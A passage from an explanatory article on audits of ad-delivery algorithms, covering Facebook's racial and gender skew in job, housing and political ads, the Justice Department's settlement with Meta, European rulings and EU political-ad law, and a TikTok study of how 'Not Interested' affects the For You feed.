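The 2019 experiments had shown that pictures strongly affect who sees an ad. In 2022 Kaplan and colleagues, including Sapiezynski, tested ads that differed only in the person shown. They first used 100 stock photos, balanced by age, gender and race, in otherwise identical ads for a career guide. They ran each ad once with white voters from Florida and Black voters from North Carolina, and once with the states swapped, which avoided the regional problem in the earlier job ads.

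When an ad's photo showed a Black person, 73.8% of the audience was Black, compared with 56.3% when it showed a white person. Ads with pictures of children went more to women, while those with pictures of teenage girls and young women went disproportionately to men aged 55 and over.

Because stock photos also differ in clothing, expression and much else, the researchers used a neural network to generate faces of the same "person" with a different race, gender or age. The skew persisted. On average, the audience was 81% Black for synthetic pictures of Black adults and 50% Black for those of white adults. In real job ads the effect was smaller but still statistically significant.

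An employer that puts a white worker in its job ad may unknowingly show the ad to fewer Black people. Because employers can no longer target job ads by gender or age, they also have fewer ways to correct a skew they notice.

### The Justice Department case

Facebook had chosen to have HUD's accusation heard in federal court, so the case went to the Justice Department. On 21 June 2022 the department sued Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, and announced a settlement the same day. According to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, this was its first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint covered Facebook's targeting options, Special Ad Audiences and ad delivery.

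Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $115,054, the most the law allowed. The sum was trivial for the company, but Meta also had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and build a system to reduce skew in their delivery. If the system wasn't good enough, the department would go back to court.

Mislove's claim that his research identified behaviour the lawsuit addressed is fair. The studies provided public evidence for two of the lawsuit's three main claims, but they did not start the case. HUD had made its accusation about ad delivery before the 2019 paper came out, and the Justice Department credited HUD's investigation.

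### Meta's system for reducing skew

Meta called its answer the Variance Reduction System. Unlike Special Ad Audiences, it works on results. While a housing ad is running, the system repeatedly compares the people who are seeing it with the people who could have seen it. For gender, the measure is:

variance = ½ × (gap in men's share + gap in women's share)

Each gap is the difference between a group's share of the ad's views and its share of all ad views by the targeted users in the previous 30 days. If men account for 50% of those earlier views but 40% of the ad's, the gaps for men and women are both 10 points, and so is the variance. The system then raises or lowers the ad's bids to bring the shares closer together. It does the same for race, which Meta estimates from surnames and ZIP codes.

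The part of the system that adjusts the bids does not receive any individual's gender or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if the adjustment works, it has the same effect as using those characteristics directly.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* sets out the targets the two sides agreed on in January 2023. By the end of that year, variance by sex had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing ads, and variance by estimated race had to be no more than 10% for 81% of them. These targets apply to ads with at least 1,000 views. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checks compliance, but Meta pays the firm and supplies the totals it relies on.

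*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reported the first independent test of the system on real ads. Korolova, who had also worked on the 2019 study, was a co-author. The researchers ran 36 pairs of identical ads and declared one ad in each pair to be a housing ad, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs used to measure race, racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Gender variance was mostly low even without the system.

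The researchers had no access to Meta's benchmark, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the ads run with the system on. This made those ads likely to look close to the benchmark. The raw figures are more convincing. The team aimed a hair product ad at an audience balanced by race, and Black users made up 60–65% of the people who saw it without the system and 43–44% with it.

With the system on, ads reached about 10% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost about 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. Imana and colleagues showed that these drawbacks were avoidable, because an alternative that split an ad's budget reached more people in every group for less money.

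They also found gaps in the settlement. It counts views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced. It also counts every ad equally, however many people see it. Meta could meet the 81% target for race while ignoring the largest 19% of ads, which accounted for 79% of views in a sample of political ads. The researchers did not claim that Meta does this.

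The settlement was also temporary. In a letter to the court, the U.S. government gave 27 June 2026 as the end of the settlement's term. The Justice Department had said the court's oversight would last until that date.

### Job ads since the settlement

The settlement did not cover job ads. Meta chose to extend the system to job and credit ads, but without the legal targets. When Imana and colleagues declared their hair product ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its audience was Black, not far below the figure without the system. They tried this with only one ad and three audiences, but the result was consistent.

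In the United States, the group Real Women in Trucking filed a charge over job ads, accusing Meta of discriminating against women and older people. The group cited more than 75 job ads that had gone mainly to men, according to *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023).

European regulators have gone further. The campaign group Global Witness advertised real vacancies on Facebook with gender-neutral wording and pictures, and repeated the test in the Netherlands and France. Facebook showed the ads for mechanics mostly to men and the ads for teachers mostly to women. *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026), an article by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, describes what followed.

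In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had used an ad algorithm with a discriminatory effect by sex, and had failed in its duty of care to Dutch users. The institute did not find discrimination by age. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights group that helped bring the complaint, said Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used gender, among other things. In its defence, Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. At the end of 2025 France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also found that Meta's algorithms discriminated unlawfully, and gave the company three months to fix the problem.

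## Audits of political ads, harmful ads and the TikTok feed

In July 2019, three months after publishing the job and housing study, Sapiezynski and his colleagues were designing a similar one about politics. A candidate who wants to change minds has to reach people who disagree, but Facebook's delivery system favours people it predicts will like an ad. In *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested whether a campaign could reach the other side's supporters, and how much more it would have to pay. They released the paper in December 2019 and a revised version in 2021.

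### Ads for Sanders and Trump

The team registered as a political advertiser and spent about $13,700, mostly on ads for President Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, who was then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination. Each had spent more on Facebook ads than anyone else in his party, so a few thousand dollars more was unlikely to affect the race. Most of the ads were copied from the Ad Library, Facebook's public archive of political ads.

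The first experiment reused the location method from the job and housing study. The researchers targeted registered Democrats in one area of North Carolina and registered Republicans in another, then swapped the areas. Democrats made up almost 70% of the people who saw the Sanders ad and just under 40% of those who saw the Trump ad. They made up 47% of those who saw a neutral ad encouraging people to vote.

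In that experiment the team had asked Facebook for clicks, and people are presumably more likely to click on an ad for a candidate they like. In most later experiments the team asked for "reach", which means showing the ad to as many different people as possible, and paid for each showing whether or not anyone clicked. The team also switched from voter records to Facebook's own labels for users likely to engage with liberal or conservative content. The skew appeared in all nine set-ups and tended to be stronger in small audiences.

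The effect did not appear when the team targeted people who had donated to political campaigns. The researchers suggested that Facebook might not know enough about these users to judge what was relevant to them. The study did not test this explanation, which would be surprising because donors are presumably more openly partisan than the average registered voter.

### The cost of reaching the other side

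The longest experiment ran for seven days in August 2019. The team aimed each ad at more than 30,000 liberal users in Michigan and a similar number of conservative users in Michigan and Wisconsin, with a budget of $100 a day for each audience. Facebook could show an ad to each person only once during the week, so it could not spend the budget on repeat showings to sympathetic users.

| | Sanders ad | Trump ad |
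|---|---|---|
| Conservatives reached on the first day | 4,772 | 7,588 |
| Price per 1,000 showings to conservatives, first day | $15.39 | $10.98 |
| Conservatives reached in the whole week | 17,964 | 21,792 |
| Cost per 1,000 liberals reached, whole week | $21 | over $40 |

A neutral ad reached about 23,000 people in each audience, so the gaps were not due to liberals and conservatives using Facebook differently.

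The likely reason is the ad auction, in which an advertiser has to bid more to win if Facebook considers the ad less relevant to a user. Facebook also seems to have delivered each ad to the cheapest users first, so the price rose as the week went on. Showing the Sanders ad to the first 1,000 liberals cost about $5, and to the first 1,000 conservatives about $10. Once it had reached 10,000 people in each audience, the next 1,000 liberals cost about $15 and the next 1,000 conservatives about $37.

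Sapiezynski has often been quoted as saying that it costs up to four times as much to reach people who disagree. That figure compares what the two campaigns paid to reach the same audience, measured after each had reached the same number of people. In the 2019 version of the paper, the campaign the audience disagreed with paid two to four times as much as its rival. In the version that Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues published in 2021, the range is two to three and a half times. Averaged over the week, the Trump ad cost about twice as much per liberal user as the Sanders ad, so four times is at best an upper limit.

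Another experiment tested whether Facebook was only responding to users' reactions. The team ran identical-looking ads with an American flag and a call to register to vote, all of which took users to the same government website. Facebook's software checks the page an ad links to, and the team served it Sanders's campaign site for one ad and Trump's for another. Delivery was still skewed towards the matching side, and reaching the first 1,000 people on the other side cost 1.4 times as much.

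Facebook's own classification of an ad was therefore enough to cause both the skew and the higher price. The penalty was smaller than for the real ads, so users' reactions may have added to the penalty on those ads, although they also gave Facebook's software more to classify.

Facebook did not dispute the measurements. According to Northeastern University's *Facebook has already decided how you’re going to vote*, Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne said it "should not come as a surprise" that ads about a candidate reached members of that candidate's party. He added that campaigns could reach anyone they wanted with the right targeting, objective and spending. But the study was partly about how much more campaigns have to spend to do that. Mislove replied that when Facebook optimises ads for relevance, it also optimises for its own profit margin.

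The researchers could describe only their own ads, and did not claim that established campaigns with large budgets get the same treatment. The Markup, a US news site, estimated from real spending in the 2020 election that Joe Biden had probably paid over $8 million more for Facebook ads than he would have at Trump's average price. However, the two campaigns chose their own audiences and messages, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to Facebook's judgement of relevance. A US television station that charged candidates different prices in this way would break the law.

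The skew's effect on voters is less clear. In an experiment described by the Cato Institute, researchers removed all political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election and found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout. This weakens the argument that skewed ads divide the public, at least over a few weeks, but not the argument that candidates should pay the same price to reach the same voters.

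### Testimony in Brussels and the EU law

Ali and colleagues doubted that US law could do much about the problem. Broadcasters have to offer rival candidates airtime on equal terms, but the courts have upheld that rule only narrowly, and partly because broadcast frequencies are scarce. The constitutional protection of political speech would probably prevent Congress from extending the rule to online platforms, though disclosure rules would have a better chance.

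On 11 July 2022, Sapiezynski testified at a European Parliament hearing in Brussels about a political advertising law that the European Union was drafting. The other speakers included Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and Carole Cadwalladr, who had investigated the data firm Cambridge Analytica. Sapiezynski repeated the warning from the job and housing study, telling the committee that limiting targeting alone would "give advertising platforms even more power to make non-transparent delivery decisions", as Northeastern University reported. He wanted the law to assign separate responsibilities to advertisers and platforms.

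He also requested data. The Ad Library showed the ads themselves and a rough breakdown of viewers by age, gender and state. It had no information on how Facebook had chosen those viewers, and too little on whom the advertisers had targeted. Two months earlier, Facebook had begun adding summaries of targeting, which Sapiezynski later used.

The day after the hearing, the centre-right EPP group called for a clear separation between ad targeting and ad delivery, according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 25 July 2022* (2022). The draft already contained rules on "amplification", so Sapiezynski's testimony did not put delivery into the law, though the timing suggests it may have influenced the EPP's call. Another committee wanted to go further and make very large platforms show randomised political ads, according to the website of Freund, a member of the European Parliament.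 Sapiezynski and his colleagues had proposed something similar for job and housing ads in 2019.

The law the EU adopted in March 2024 covers both targeting and delivery. Platforms need a user's explicit consent before using personal data to target political ads. They may not use data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation for targeting or for optimising delivery. The law doesn't ban narrow targeting altogether. Political ads must also carry a label showing, among other things, who paid for them and how much, according to the European Commission. The rules have applied in full since 10 October 2025.

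Google and Meta chose to stop selling political ads in the EU instead. Google announced its decision in November 2024, and Meta followed in July 2025, calling the law's requirements unworkable. Both had withdrawn by the time the rules took full effect, so it remains unclear how either company would deliver political ads under the new restrictions.

### Targeting by proxy

In January 2022 Facebook removed targeting options that referred to political affiliation, race, religion and other sensitive subjects. The change would be ineffective if advertisers could use other options for the same purpose. In *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied how political advertisers targeted their ads after the change. They collected targeting data from the Ad Library for more than 22,000 accounts that ran political ads in the five weeks before the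 US midterm elections of November 2022. Together these advertisers had used over 19,000 different interests, behaviours and demographic traits.

An interest can be a proxy for another trait, such as race. Most Facebook users interested in country music, for example, are white. The researchers measured such links in two ways, without relying on the interest's name. They checked how common each interest was in Custom Audiences containing only one party's voters or one racial group. They also looked at which Facebook pages were popular among people with that interest, and compared those pages with existing ratings of websites' political bias. The two methods produced similar results.

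Some proxies for race would be hard to guess. Facebook's category for the 1985 film *The Breakfast Club* consisted mainly of Black users, probably because its software had confused the film with a radio show of the same name. An advertiser could still use the category to include or exclude Black voters.

Advertisers on both sides had spent millions of dollars targeting or excluding audiences through interests that skewed strongly by party or race. The data don't show their motives, and some campaigns may have just used interests that had worked before. Facebook's restrictions didn't prevent this, whatever the motive, much as removing gender from Special Ad Audiences had failed to balance those audiences. Sapiezynski and colleagues called for more transparency and for regulation that takes "a radically different approach" to the abuse of narrow targeting.

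### Who sees harmful ads

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) examined the ads that real people saw, whereas the delivery experiments described so far all used ads that the researchers had placed themselves. The 132 participants installed a browser extension that saved every ad in their Facebook feed for three months, along with Facebook's explanation of how the advertiser had targeted it. Data collection ran from November 2021 to September 2022.

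The team collected about 88,500 different ads, nearly all of them from these 132 people. The researchers and two trained students labelled 32,587 of the ads by hand. To decide whether an ad was deceptive, they visited the advertised website and read reviews of the company. Each month the participants rated a selection of the ads they had been shown. They disliked about half of those labelled deceptive, clickbait or apparently against Facebook's rules, compared with 29% of neutral ones. They also disliked ads on sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling and weight loss more than neutral ads. The researchers called these four groups "problematic".

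Problematic ads made up 10% of what the median participant saw, but more than three times that share for some people. Of the 132 participants, 36 received 80% of the showings of deceptive ads. Age was one of the clearest factors. The share of problematic ads was about five percentage points higher for people born before 1980 than for younger people, after taking gender, race and education into account. It was about six points lower for women than for men, mainly because women saw fewer financial ads. That gap is harder to interpret, because the financial category included ordinary savings accounts as well as expensive loans.

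Advertisers were partly responsible for the age gap, since they aimed deceptive ads and clickbait at older people more often than they did neutral ads. To isolate Facebook's role, the team looked only at the ads, about a fifth of the total, whose advertisers had kept the default targeting setting, which covers all US adults. Among these ads, the gap between older and younger people was nearly eight points, so targeting by advertisers could not have been the only cause.

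Black participants saw more clickbait overall but not among the untargeted ads, which suggests that advertisers' choices were responsible. Hispanic participants saw more deceptive ads, but only among the untargeted ones, which suggests that Facebook was responsible. However, the study included just 16 Hispanic participants.

The age result is the strongest part of the study, but it has limits. The extension worked only on desktop computers. The researchers also did not know the advertisers' budgets, so a difference in the cost of reaching older people could explain some of the gap. They could not separate Facebook's predictions from users' past clicks either. If older people click on more clickbait, the algorithm may then show them more of it.

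### Rejecting videos on TikTok

In December 2023 Sapiezynski co-wrote a report for Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, on Facebook users who try to escape distressing content, subtitled "The platform will not let you escape". The TikTok study that Kaplan and colleagues published in May 2026 tested a similar problem under controlled conditions on the For You page, TikTok's main feed, which adapts to what users watch as well as what they like or follow. Users can reject a video by skipping it or by marking it "Not Interested", an option that appears only when they press and hold the video or open the share menu.

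Comparing the two is difficult because accounts that start out the same soon receive different videos. The team therefore developed a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, which could then behave differently. To test this, they made four copies of an account that had favored cooking videos and compared the next 200 videos TikTok had queued for each. The copies received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history.

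In a preliminary test, the researchers made six copies of another cooking account. Two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them within two seconds, and two marked them "Not Interested". Each pair saw a total of 400 videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button, which was not significantly different from the share for an account with no history. The accounts using the button had watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so the button worked even though watching normally counts as a sign of interest.

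The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. The team chose fitness and betting partly because such videos can harm some viewers, for example people with an eating disorder or a gambling problem. Each run had three stages of 200 videos:

1. A test account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on the topic that appeared in its feed. In the example runs that the paper describes, the topic made up 38% to 44.5% of the feed. For an account that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% and the other topics 1.5% each.
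2. Four copies of the account rejected the topic, two by skipping and two with the button. The button worked significantly better in ten of the fifteen runs, and there was no clear difference in the other five.
3. One account from each pair began watching the topic again, while the other continued to reject it.

The researchers counted a "relapse" if the account that had resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than the account paired with it.

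| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

It is debatable whether a relapse is a fault. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may well want more of them, and a feed that ignored the change would also be frustrating. A relapse is more worrying for someone trying to give up gambling, who may watch a betting video in a weak moment and then get more. Betting had the fewest relapses, but that may be partly because betting videos are rare on TikTok, which gave the accounts fewer chances to start watching again.

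The accounts used an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, to decide which videos were on topic, based on the description, hashtags and creator's profile but not the video itself. In a check against four human labellers, who saw the same text, it was right about 94% to 96% of the time. It rarely labelled an unrelated video as on topic, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the true cooking percentages were probably higher. The check may have been too easy, since the team had found half the videos by searching for the topic's keywords.

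The test accounts behaved more simply than people do. They never liked a video or followed anyone, and they rejected every video they recognised as on topic. Each had only one interest and did not develop a new one to replace it, as a real user might. Kaplan and colleagues therefore did not claim that the button works as well for ordinary users, many of whom have complained that it does nothing. A drop in unwanted videos can be statistically significant and still be much smaller than users expect.
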